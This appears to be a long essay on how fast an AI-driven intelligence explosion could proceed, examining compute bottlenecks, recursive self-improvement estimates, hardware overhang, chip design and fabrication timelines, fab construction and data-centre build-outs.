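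Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's leading language model of 2020, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments on that scale. Small experiments can also replace large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could find bugs before a run begins, choose experiments more carefully and stop each one once its result was clear. It could also concentrate on prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning (short additional training), which need little computing power. Eth and Davidson concede that all these workarounds might slow progress and lower returns substantially.

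The reply that researchers can run experiments that use less compute fails if useful experiments must always be the size of the latest model. Developers have many more chips than they had five years ago, but the leading models have grown as well, so the number of full-sized experiments they can run has grown much less. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tested both possibilities on data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour were strong substitutes in their first model, but strong complements once they allowed for experiments at the scale of the leading models. The same data therefore support either side, depending on what counts as an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive.

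Fixed hardware could also slow software progress because some algorithms help only at large scale, and researchers may have been collecting the easy discoveries that each new scale made available. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that algorithms for the main training phase improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The economists also write down an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 1 to 10 lifts capability from 10 to 100, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until someone installs more chips.

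The economists' less worrying explanation for the pattern is that companies expecting to have more chips next year look for algorithms that suit more chips. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for a different kind of algorithm and find it. Randomly assigning research teams different amounts of labour and computing power would decide the matter, but nobody has done this yet. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the experiment but note that it would be expensive.

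Even if we knew that researchers and chips were strong complements, we would not know how much research could speed up before a shortage of chips limited it. The table assumes that researchers and chips matter equally today. A laboratory with ten slow researchers and a warehouse full of idle chips could speed up a great deal before it ran short of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies two- to threefold, so chips may have become the less scarce input. If so, the first wave of AI researchers could speed up research more than the table suggests before running short of chips.

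### Training time as a floor

If each generation can design only a slightly better successor, the months spent on training add up. Under Ord's theorem, a fixed minimum training time per generation would rule out a singularity, though a two-month minimum would still allow six generations a year.

Eth and Davidson expect training time to fall. Suppose a run takes two months and better algorithms then make training 30 times more efficient. The developer could use a factor of three of that gain to shorten the next run to 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more powerful model. They argue that if each run is somewhat shorter than the last, training time could eventually approach zero, so retraining would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it.

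But runs can keep getting shorter without their length approaching zero. Runs of 2, 1½, 1⅓, 1¼ months and so on never take less than one month. For the length to approach zero, developers would have to keep using a substantial share of every efficiency gain to shorten runs instead of increasing capability, so each cycle would be faster but achieve less.

Today's training times are also partly a commercial choice, because developers weigh finishing earlier against the price of chips and the other uses for them. If final training runs took 10 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, the company's whole research fleet could have done all of that year's final training in about five weeks, assuming the work could be spread over every chip without losing efficiency. All experiments would have had to stop during those weeks. In an intelligence explosion, when a model might be out of date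 within weeks, developers would have a much stronger reason to pause experiments so that training finished sooner.

Between training runs, AI systems can still be improved in ways that need no new run, but as Ord argued, these improvements may soon run out. Training time therefore seems to limit how short each cycle of the main loop can be. That limit looks well below the present three months or so, but nobody has shown whether it is closer to a month or a day.

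### How strong the loop is now

Cunningham and colleagues tried to determine whether AI already improves itself strongly enough for progress to accelerate without more staff or chips. They multiply three numbers and check whether the product exceeds 1.

The first number is the return to research. They assume algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled every year, which gives a return of 1. The second is the gain in capability from better algorithms. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate that tripling efficiency adds about 7 points. The third is the extra research that each point makes possible. They find almost no direct evidence for it, so they calculate how large it would have to be and get about 15 per cent more research per point.

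Progress keeps its pace only if each tripling of efficiency increases research enough for the next tripling to arrive as quickly. Seven points at 15 per cent each, compounded, give nearly three times as much research, which is about the amount required.

The economists then estimated how close the loop is to sustaining itself. Claude Opus 4.8, a 2026 model from Anthropic, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Early studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. Seven points at that rate would less than double the amount of research, so by this calculation the loop is not yet self-sustaining.

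The fourfold figure is probably too high, because it comes from engineers' own impressions and because human labour is only one of the inputs to research. Correcting either error would put the value even further below the threshold. But 9 per cent is an average over a period in which AI became useful only near the end. If the whole gain had come in the last 8 points, it would have been 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold. The economists think the effect is growing.

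The threshold is at least as uncertain as the estimate. Cunningham and colleagues assume threefold algorithmic progress a year, but they also cite a 2026 estimate by Ho of tenfold a year for all software improvements together. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the estimated 9. Changing one uncertain number is therefore enough to reverse the conclusion. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and says that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

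Most of the other figures that AI companies publish measure activity. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, which summarises Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before it released its coding agent, Claude Code. Cunningham and colleagues add that Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But more code does not necessarily mean more discoveries, and an AI system may write longer programs than a person would. Technical workers in a wider METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Anthropic's figures on judgement are more relevant. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than the company's researchers in 64 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent for Claude models from 2025.

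OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, highlighted an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from near zero in February to about $600 in late August. He guessed that the steep rise from late July came from access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Such spending suggests that researchers find the agents valuable, but it doesn't measure research output.

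Output is easier to measure in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. METR estimated that each one-per-cent gain took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed, so the whole 33-fold gain would have taken about 5,600 hours. AI agents had contributed little to the contest. METR then gave six AI models the already optimised program from March 2026 and let each spend up to $10,000 on improving it.

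The choice of starting point matters because AI may be good mainly at finding the easy gains. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with an apple harvest. The robot picks the low fruit quickly, which looks impressive on an untouched tree, but it may add little once people have cleared the lower branches. A more capable agent can reach higher fruit. The loop can keep going only if each improvement increases the agent's capability faster than the remaining improvements get harder to find.

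Progress might also come in spurts. Cunningham and colleagues describe a training process with two parts, only one of which AI can improve, so Amdahl's law limits the total gain. Some parts also have low limits. Code that already uses a chip at 50 per cent of its capacity can become at most twice as fast. Progress could therefore accelerate for several months and then stop accelerating until AI learns to improve the other part.

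METR later found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025. This is consistent with a loop that is getting stronger, but it does not show that the loop could sustain itself on fixed hardware, because developers were adding chips throughout.

### Hardware overhang

The number of chips available when the decisive software arrives also affects how sharply a software explosion begins. Solomonoff and Moravec expected cheap, powerful computers to lead fairly soon to human-level AI. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) examined what would follow if the software took much longer.

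Sandberg's *Why early singularities are softer* (2010) summarises the argument. If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will appear as soon as the largest affordable computer can run it. That computer will have no room for extra copies, so the explosion can at first go only as fast as the hardware supply grows. If software is the limit, hardware will have been good enough for years and will have kept improving. The first human-level AI will then have a hardware overhang, meaning a stock of spare computing power, and thousands of copies could start work immediately. An early explosion should therefore be soft and a late one sharp. Sandberg thought it hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth.

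The later the software arrives, the larger the overhang. If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and the software arrives five years after the hardware is ready, there will be nearly 400 times as much computing power as the software needs.

Sandberg says the software would arrive late because some steps in developing it have to happen one after another. He doubts that 10,000 people could achieve in one year what 1,000 achieve in ten, because some insights are rare and some experiments must finish before the next can begin. The same limits would hold back thousands of copies of an AI, which weakens the argument's conclusion. An overhang would help more if developers used it to make each copy think faster, but the copies would still have to wait for their experiments.

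In 2026 few AI chips are idle, and developers complain of shortages. By Sandberg's test this looks like the soft case, since the leading models are close to the largest that their developers can afford. But he assumed that running the first human-level AI would take nearly all of the largest computer. With current methods, training a model takes far more chips than running one copy of it, so when training ends the same chips can run a vast number of copies. An overhang can therefore exist even when every chip is busy, because developers can move chips between jobs. OpenAI's 100-fold increase in AI coding shows that they can do so within months.

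Two things could make this overhang smaller than the number of copies implies. Chips that are running AI researchers can't also run those researchers' experiments. And the first systems to match human experts may need a great deal of computation. Eth and Davidson consider the possibility that such a system needs thousands of seconds of thought to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, until better software reduced the thinking time needed.

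The argument also complicates attempts to slow AI down. If developers paused software work for a year while factories kept making chips at the present rate, the stock of chips would more than triple, and that much more hardware would be available for the next breakthrough. Sandberg listed deliberately slowing Moore's law as a possible precaution, but he doubted that anyone would want it.

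## A new chip made in an existing factory

When software gains run out, an AI system can try to improve the chips themselves. The quickest way to get better hardware is to design a new chip that a factory can make with its existing machines, though making the chip still takes months.

An AI accelerator is a chip specialised for the arithmetic that AI models perform. AMD's MI455X, for example, has 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of silicon, in one package with stacks of fast memory. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) describes the development of a modern chip as a relay race with 13 legs that lasts several years.

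### From idea to finished chip

The designers first decide what the chip should do, how much power it may use and what it may cost. They then choose its architecture, meaning its main blocks, its memory and the connections between them. In logic design, engineers write code that specifies what every part does at each tick of the chip's clock. Usually about 20 to 30 per cent of this code is new, and companies reuse or buy the rest.

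In verification, engineers search that code for errors by simulating the chip, feeding it millions of randomly generated inputs and comparing its outputs with the correct ones. In layout, software converts the code into logic gates, places them on the silicon and routes the wires. Once the layout passes its final checks, the company sends it to the factory, a step called tape-out.

Mask makers then turn the drawings into masks. A machine projects each layer's pattern through a mask onto a wafer, a disc of silicon that holds many chips. After the factory processes the wafers, a packaging plant cuts out the chips, tests them and joins them to their memory. Engineers power on the first samples and look for faults. They usually have to correct the design and have the chip made again before volume production starts.

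| Step | Typical duration | Kind of time |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture, logic design, verification, layout | About 18 months, with overlaps | Design |
| Masks | 1 to 2 weeks per mask | Build |
| Wafer processing | 10 to 20 weeks | Build |
| Packaging and testing | About 6 weeks | Build |
| Fault-finding, correction and re-manufacture | Months for each round | Both |
| Heat test of finished chips | 3 to 7 days, or up to 6 weeks for cars and aircraft | Build |

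The 18-month figure comes from one design-software executive, who gave it for a new Apple chip in Semiconductor Engineering's *What Will That Chip Cost*. The packaging time comes from a model in *Supply Chain Aware Computer Architecture*, by Ning, Tziantzioulis and Wentzlaff. They relied on public sources because chip companies keep their real schedules secret, and they warn that nobody outside the industry can check the model's absolute values.

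Part of the time spent designing a chip is spent waiting for computers to run tests. Verification takes about half of a project's time, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*, and one full set of tests can occupy a processor core for thousands of hours. A faster thinker would still have to wait for these tests, though it could spread them over many computers.

### Why a wafer takes months

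A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, machines coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, expose it through a mask, etch the pattern, add new material, then clean and measure the result. An advanced chip needs 600 to 1,000 steps or more, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*, which was published before "7nm" chips reached production. (Labels like "7nm" name manufacturing processes, and newer processes have smaller numbers.) At that time, the average factory took 1 to 1.5 days per mask layer, and the best took 0.8.

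A 28nm chip had 40 to 50 mask layers and took roughly 40 days to make. The industry expected a 7nm chip to have 80 to 85 layers and take 80 to 85 days. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines reduce the number of exposures, and ASML expected them to save at least a month at 7nm, but newer chips are also more complicated. A 2nm chip typically takes 120 days (van Gerven, 2025, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*).

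Wafers spend most of this time waiting. They travel in boxes of 25, called lots, and each lot queues for the same kinds of machine dozens of times as layers are added. In jms_embedded's forum thread *Durations of process steps*, an industry user puts the average time at 2.5 to 3.5 times what a wafer would need in an empty factory. At that ratio, processing takes only 34 to 48 of the 120 days. jms_embedded estimates 5 to 16 hours of processing per layer, or 17 to 53 days for an 80-layer chip. Neither estimate is authoritative, but they roughly agree.

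Even the processing time includes some waiting. A lithography machine may need only a minute for each wafer, yet a lot can spend 45 minutes there because every wafer has to wait for the rest of the lot. As an illustration, a thousand ten-minute steps with no waiting would take about a week, which suggests that the physical processes account for a small part of today's four months.

The queues exist largely because the machines are expensive, so owners want to keep them busy, and the busier a machine is, the longer lots wait for it. A factory that starts 4,000 lots a month and has 12,000 in progress takes three months to finish each one. If it kept only 4,000 in progress at the same starting rate, each would take one month. But with fewer lots waiting, more machines would stand idle whenever an earlier machine stopped, and output would probably fall. An AI developer with a factory to itself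 might accept lower output to get each new design sooner.

### Rush lots

Chip factories already sell faster production. A batch of wafers designated a "hot lot" goes to the front of every queue, which delays other lots. According to *Rebuilding Intel* (Patel and Xie, 2023), a leading-edge wafer that normally takes about ten weeks can be ready in a few weeks if the factory ignores the cost. Intel estimated that it rushed two to three times as many wafers as its competitors and lost 8 to 10 per cent of its output as a result.

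Customers of a busy contract factory may gain less. One user of the forum reported paying $2.5 million to receive a 5nm chip ten days sooner, and added in *Durations of process steps* that even lots in this fastest class took about two months. This is one person's account of one order.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022, has promised a much shorter time. It processes wafers one at a time instead of in batches, and claims 50 days for a normal 2nm lot and 15 for a rushed one. In July 2025 it obtained working test transistors 12 days after its first lot entered the factory, according to Converge Digest. But a transistor is much simpler than a finished chip, and Rapidus was reportedly struggling to produce working SRAM, the fast memory inside processors (Shilov 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*). The 15 days is therefore still a target, and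 the few weeks that Patel and Xie describe are a safer estimate of the current minimum time for wafer processing.

Rushing helps with samples more than with large orders. In the model by Ning and colleagues, production time is the number of wafers divided by the factory's weekly output, plus the time one wafer takes to pass through. An order of 100,000 wafers from a factory that makes 25,000 a month takes four months of output plus about four and a half months for the wafers to pass through, or about eight and a half months in all. Cutting the time each wafer takes to pass through to 15 days would still leave a total of four and a half months. Any further reduction would need more machines or better use of existing ones.

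A factory also has to learn to make each new chip reliably. On the most advanced processes, it takes about a year after tape-out to reach a commercial yield, meaning a high enough share of working chips, according to Futurum's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed*. On mature processes, it took three to six months. A company that needs AI chips urgently could accept a poor yield and throw more chips away.

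### When the first chip is wrong

In Siemens' *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), only 5 per cent of respondents on custom-chip projects reported first-silicon success, meaning the first version made was good enough to go into production. In 2024 the figure was 14.4 per cent. Historically it had been around 30 per cent, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*.

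The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 2026 survey had 320 participants on custom-chip projects, so 5 per cent is at most 16 people. Siemens also changed how it recruited participants in 2024, which weakens comparisons with earlier years, and many participants now work on unusually complex processors and AI accelerators. In this survey, a failure is any chip that needed another version, even if it worked well apart from a few faults.

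The delay a fault causes depends on where it is. If it is in the upper wiring, engineers may need to replace only a few masks. According to a reader's comment at SemiAnalysis, factories often keep some wafers half-finished, with the transistors made but not the wires, so the corrected version needs only the remaining layers. A deeper fault requires new verification, a largely new set of masks, and wafers made from the beginning. Based on the durations above, making and packaging alone take roughly four to six months at normal speed.

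AMD usually needs two or three versions of a server processor, but Intel's Sapphire Rapids needed 12. If each version took ten weeks and none overlapped, the 12 would have spent 120 weeks in the factory. Patel and Xie also heard rumours from former employees that some Intel teams would rather rush a sample through the factory than finish simulating it. A very fast designer would have the opposite incentive, since simulation would take it little time compared with a build.

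Engineers can run some experiments without building a new chip. They can work around some faults by changing the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. They can also use a beam of ions to cut and rejoin wires on a finished chip, then run it to test the repair before ordering new masks. Designers scatter unused gates across the chip for later repairs.

### Could a superintelligence get it right first time?

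Many present failures look avoidable. Errors in the chip's logic, which simulation can expose before tape-out, are still a major reason why chips have to be made again, according to Siemens. Most projects are also behind schedule, so some teams presumably send out designs they wanted to test for longer. An AI system that could do a year's verification in a week would remove that time pressure. The 5 per cent success rate is therefore weak evidence about what a superintelligence could achieve.

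One limit of simulation that more intelligence would not entirely remove is its speed. Engineers can copy a chip's logic onto an emulator, a large array of reconfigurable chips, but this runs at about 50 million clock ticks a second. Simulation in ordinary software is about a thousand times slower than that. A real chip running at 2 billion ticks a second does in one hour what takes an emulator 40 hours and a single software simulation about four and a half years. Some faults appear only after very long runs or rare coincidences, so running a real chip for an afternoon can reveal faults that months of simulation missed.

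A more intelligent designer could choose better tests instead of running more of them. It could also use formal verification, in which software proves mathematically that a property holds for every possible input. Today's tools can do this only for parts of a chip, because the calculation for a whole chip is too large. A superintelligence might be able to verify much more of a chip, perhaps by designing chips that are easier to prove correct.

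But a proof covers only the property someone has written down. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* points out that a product may still fail under real use even if every block is correct, every test passes and the software starts up in an emulator. For example, a sudden workload might make one block draw so much current that another slows down. Better reasoning could anticipate many such interactions, but only if the model of the chip includes the physical effects that cause them.

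Those effects have to be measured. A factory gives designers a package of models and rules that describes how its transistors and wires behave. For a new process, the first package comes entirely from physical simulation and has wide margins of error. Later versions add measurements from test chips. A design for an old, well-measured process therefore has a much better chance of working the first time than one for a process still in development.

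Manufacturing also varies, so two chips made from the same design can differ in speed and power use. Designers allow for this by checking the design against the slowest and highest-power chips that the factory is likely to make. The design can then work without anyone knowing the exact properties of each chip, but the safety margins reduce performance somewhat. A superintelligence that wanted its first design to work could choose wider margins and accept a slightly slower chip.

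A superintelligence could probably get an ordinary chip design right the first time on a mature process much more often than people do, but not every time. The owner would have to decide whether to order a large batch without waiting for a sample.

### AI systems that design chips

The best-known early claim came from Google, whose researchers reported in 2021 that an AI system could arrange a chip's large blocks in under six hours, at least as well as people could. Researchers elsewhere who tried to reproduce the method found that older software matched or beat it, and Google replied that they had not trained the system properly. Google has used the method on several generations of its own AI chips that have been manufactured, so the dispute is about whether the method beats older software. Even a large gain would have shortened only one stage of the design.

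By 2025, researchers were giving AI agents more of the chip design process. *ASIC-Agent* (2025) has separate agents for testing a design and for turning it into a physical layout. In *Architect in the Loop Agentic Hardware Design and Verification* (2025), an agent designed several simple processors and tested and corrected its own code, but people still helped it debug. The paper recommends keeping a human architect involved.

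In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) report that their agent turned a 219-word description into a complete, factory-ready processor layout in 12 hours without human help. The agent designed the logic, wrote the tests and made the corrections needed for signals to arrive on time. The researchers estimate that the processor would run at 1.48 gigahertz and perform about as well as a cheap Intel laptop chip from 2011. They calculated the speed from the design rather than measuring it on a manufactured chip.

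The processor is also only 70 micrometres square. The largest chip that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, 26 by 33 millimetres, has about 175,000 times the area. Much of a large chip consists of repeated blocks, so it is not 175,000 times harder to design, but many serious faults arise in the interactions between blocks. The same team later had an agent build an AI inference accelerator in 80 hours, according to the title of a report cited in *CHIA* (2026).

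Other agents have tested their designs on real hardware without having a chip made. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a person set the goals and agents improved a simple processor. The worker agents ran 115 simulations, prepared 40 versions for a reconfigurable chip, and ran four tests on the chip itself. Testing this way takes hours or days, while having a chip made takes months. But a reconfigurable chip is slower than a purpose-built one, and tests on it provide little information about how the final chip will behave.

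AI developers are also using their models to help design their own chips. In October 2025 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that its models had found ways to shrink parts of the accelerator it was designing with the chip company Broadcom. He added that human experts would have found the same improvements, but perhaps a month later. OpenAI was describing its own product, and saving a month on some components would not necessarily shorten the design of the whole chip by a month.

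These results make a large reduction in design time plausible, but none of them shows it for a leading accelerator. Companies may also use the gain to design more complex chips rather than to finish sooner. Wong and colleagues report that chip complexity grows by about 50 per cent a year and designers' productivity by about 20 per cent, so the work per chip rises by about a quarter each year. If it kept rising at that rate, it would offset a tenfold gain in productivity in about ten years.

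### The whole cycle with faster design

The following schedule is illustrative but fits the durations above. Design takes 18 months, making samples takes 3 months and testing them takes 1. Engineers find a fault in the tests and repair it in 2 months. A second round of samples and tests takes 4 months. Volume production takes 6 months from new masks to the first large delivery. The total is 34 months, of which 20 are design time and 14 are build time.

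| Case | Design time (months) | Build time (months) | Total (months) | Times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20 | 14 | 34 | 1 |
| Design ten times faster, one fault | 2 | 14 | 16 | 2.1 |
| Instant design, one fault | 0 | 14 | 14 | 2.4 |
| Instant and faultless design, samples tested first | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Instant and faultless design, straight to volume | 0 | 6 | 6 | 5.7 |

Once design is ten times faster, accuracy matters more than further speed. Making design instant saves only 2 more months. Avoiding the fault saves 4 months, and being confident enough to skip the samples saves another 4.

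A rich company that isn't certain of its design could start a rushed sample lot and a volume batch on the same day. If the design is right, the batch is ready after 6 months, instead of the 10 it would take if the company waited for the samples. If the samples reveal a fault after 4 months, the company can repair the design at once and start a new batch, which is still ready after 10 months. The company would then lose the cost of the first batch, which would be $500 million to $750 million for 25,000 wafers at the $20,000 to $30,000 that Futurum gives for an advanced wafer.

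The first few chips could arrive much sooner than a large delivery. If masks took one week, Rapidus met its 15-day target and packaging fell from six weeks to two, a perfect design would become a working chip in about five weeks. A few hundred chips would be enough to test the next design, but they would add almost nothing to the computing power of a company that owns millions.

### New designs and new processes

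The effect of a six-month cycle would depend on how much each new design could improve on the last with the same manufacturing process. Forethought reports that each doubling of hardware research has historically produced roughly five doublings of computing power per dollar, but that figure includes gains from both better designs and better manufacturing processes.

In 2023, Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said that the speed at which a single Nvidia chip runs AI models had increased a thousandfold in about ten years. He attributed a factor of only 2.5 to new manufacturing processes and the other factor of 400 to design, including simpler number formats (16), more powerful instructions (12.5) and skipping calculations that involve zeros (2). Measured in doublings, design accounts for about 87 per cent of the gain and manufacturing for 13 per cent.

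This is one designer's breakdown of one kind of performance, and it probably understates the importance of manufacturing, because newer processes fit more transistors onto a chip, which designers need for their new circuits. Some of the design gains also can't be repeated many times. Nvidia went from 32-bit to 8-bit numbers, and only three more halvings would reach a single bit.

Even so, design gains on a fixed process could be large for a while. The last 400-fold gain took people ten years, or about 1.8-fold a year. If AI systems found the next one much faster, chips could improve greatly before anyone installed a new process. But Forethought estimates that the present kind of chip can improve only 100-fold, even with better processes, which suggests that design gains would end before reaching 400-fold.

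Further gains would then depend on new processes, which take longer because the factory has to learn to make something new. Intel gave early customers a preliminary description of its 18A process in September 2022, released the final version in July 2024 and launched its first 18A processors in January 2026. Large customers can gain up to 15 per cent by working with a factory to adapt its standard circuits to their chips. Larger changes to the process often need new machines as well.

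## New chip factories and data centres

A better design gets more computing out of each wafer, but factory capacity limits the number of wafers. Once the existing factories are full, an AI developer that wants more chips needs somebody to build another factory. It also needs more data centres, the buildings that supply the chips with power and cooling.

### Building a chip factory

Builders prepare the ground and put up a shell that shields the machines from vibration, since even a nearby railway can disturb them. They fit out a clean room, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers, and connect it to water, power, gases and chemicals. Technicians then install the machines, make test wafers and adjust the process until enough of the chips work.

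VerWey (2021), in *No Permits, No Fabs*, compared 635 chip factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020. They took an average of 682 days, a little under two years, to go from the start of construction to the start of production. This excludes the time spent getting permits before construction and most of the year or so that an advanced process needs to reach a good yield.

Average build times ran from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia, with South Korea at 620, Taiwan at 654, China at 701 and the Americas at 736. Most of the difference must come from how people organise the work, since concrete sets no faster in Japan than in Arizona. Factory size seems to matter little. China's 32 largest factories, each able to start at least 100,000 wafers a month, took 655 days on average, compared with 701 for Chinese factories of all sizes.

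Experience building factories probably matters more. In the United States, the average construction time rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while the number of new factories fell from 55 to 22. China built 14 factories in the 1990s and 95 in the 2010s, and its average construction time fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* also attributes slow construction in the United States to a shortage of builders with the right experience, who are in demand in other industries.

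VerWey puts much of the blame on American permits. His figures can't show how much delay permits cause, because they count time only from the start of construction and leave out any delay before it. Permits can still slow a site that is already under construction. At GlobalFoundries' factory in Malta, New York, local officials were working out of a trailer in 2022 to process the paperwork, according to CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* (2022).

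Recent projects show a similar gap. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in April 2021 and reached volume production about three and a half years later, in late 2024. TrendForce reported a one-year delay. TSMC's factory in Kumamoto, Japan, took about two years and eight months, from April 2022 to December 2024, though it makes older and simpler chips. Rapidus broke ground in northern Japan in September 2023 and had its first working test transistors 22 months later. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* puts the American building time at twice Taiwan's, a wider gap than in VerWey's averages.

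Companies sometimes delay factories for commercial reasons rather than because of construction problems. TrendForce reported that Intel had moved the opening of its Ohio factory from 2025 to the end of 2026. Intel has since moved it to 2030 or later because it wants to match its spending to demand. A large enough order from a customer might have led Intel to finish the factory sooner, but a superintelligence could not have done so by planning the work better.

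Raising the yield also takes time because each round of tests needs finished wafers. If a lot takes four months, engineers who wait for one result before starting the next test get three rounds a year. They would get 24 if each lot took 15 days, as Rapidus has promised for rushed lots. A more intelligent engineer would learn more from each round, so raising the yield may be the stage of opening a factory that a superintelligence could shorten most.

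### The machines inside

The building shell accounts for only 20 to 40 per cent of a new chip factory's cost, and machines account for most of the rest. ASML, the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, expects to ship about 65 of the standard type in 2026, up from 44 in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

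One of these machines costs $300 million to $400 million. Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, explains how it works in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*. The machine drops tiny beads of molten tin and hits each one three times with a laser, until the tin gives off ultraviolet light. Curved mirrors carry the light to the mask and then to the wafer. The mask and the wafer move rapidly in opposite directions while the machine keeps them aligned to within about a nanometre, a millionth of a millimetre.

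An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source, a plant in Connecticut makes the stage that moves the mask, and the wafer stage and optics come from Europe. ASML assembles and tests the whole lithography machine in the Netherlands, then takes it apart for shipping. It fills 40 freight containers, which travel on 20 trucks and three cargo planes. Engineers reassemble it at the customer's factory and repeat the tests.

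The mirrors come from the German company Zeiss, which says that each one takes months to produce and that, if it were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a tenth of a millimetre tall. Patel guesses that fewer than a thousand highly specialised people at Zeiss do this work. Their German site limits ASML's output, according to Tom's Hardware, and Zeiss is expanding it. Patel puts the number of suppliers at more than ten thousand, counting the suppliers' own suppliers.

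Customers wait more than a year for an EUV machine after ordering it. ASML used to keep each machine in its clean rooms for about 22 weeks of that time and is now cutting this to 15 or 16 weeks, according to TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster*. The company is dropping some tests, converting research space to production and working with suppliers to remove shortages. A shorter build also frees each clean-room bay sooner, so going from 22 weeks to 15½ would let the same bays produce about 40 per cent more machines, provided that the parts arrived on time.

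A new kind of machine takes far longer. High-NA machines are the next generation of EUV machines, with wider optics that print finer details. ASML shipped the first modules of the first one to Intel in December 2023, after a decade of research and development (Middleton, 2024, *5 things you should know about High NA EUV lithography*). The machine came in 250 crates, and 250 engineers needed about six months to install it before they could start calibrating it (Tom's Hardware, *Intel shares biggest unboxing video ever*). In July 2026, ASML announced that Intel was using High-NA machines to make some of the processors it sells.

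A designer that worked instantly could therefore have saved much of the decade of research, although experiments took up some of that time. The two and a half years between the first shipment and the first products were mostly build time, because engineers had to install the machine, run wafers through it and repair what failed. The machine also needed many parts. According to ZEISS, the optics that project the pattern have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tonnes, and the illumination system has another 25,000 parts.

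### Colossus, a data centre in 122 days

Data centres are much simpler than chip factories, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has built one quickly. It says it built the first stage of Colossus, in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days in 2024, and increased the number of chips from 100,000 to 200,000 in another 92 days. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said a system of this kind normally takes three years to plan and another year to get working.

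xAI did not start from bare ground. It moved into an empty Electrolux appliance factory that already had walls, a roof, a floor strong enough for heavy equipment, and roads. It still had to put in the cooling, the power distribution, the racks of chips and the network cables. Nor do the 122 days include making the chips.

The building's grid connection was far too small for 100,000 chips. xAI brought in gas generators on trailers, so it needed no new power station, and used large batteries to smooth out sudden swings in power demand during training. The Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that supplies the region's power, approved 150 megawatts for the site only in November 2024, more than three months after Musk announced that training there had started.

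The county health department granted xAI a permit for 15 gas turbines in July 2025, after xAI had been running turbines there for about a year. Environmental groups argued that it had needed the permit from the start. xAI was fast partly because of good engineering and partly because it didn't wait for grid power or a permit, and people living nearby were exposed to the pollution.

xAI built its second site, Colossus 2, in the same way. It bought a warehouse in Memphis in March 2025 and put turbines across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, on the site of an old power plant, where state rules let temporary turbines run for a year without a permit. By late August, six months after the purchase, SemiAnalysis counted enough cooling equipment for about 200 megawatts. It reported that Oracle and its partners had taken 15 months to reach a similar size at a site built for OpenAI in Texas.

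The comparison suggests that a well-organised company can more than halve the time it takes to build a data centre, using ordinary workers and equipment that someone else already has in stock. It is harder to say how much faster a superintelligence could be. It would need almost no time for planning, but xAI had already shortened that stage. Most of the remaining work was moving, connecting and testing thousands of heavy objects.

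### Waiting for power

A company that builds quickly can still run out of power equipment. Patel says that a large part of Google's $180 billion of investment in 2026 is for later years, including deposits on turbines for 2028 and 2029. Few companies can cast turbine blades, which have to survive great heat and stress. Turbine makers can't deliver many more turbines until they or their suppliers add casting capacity.

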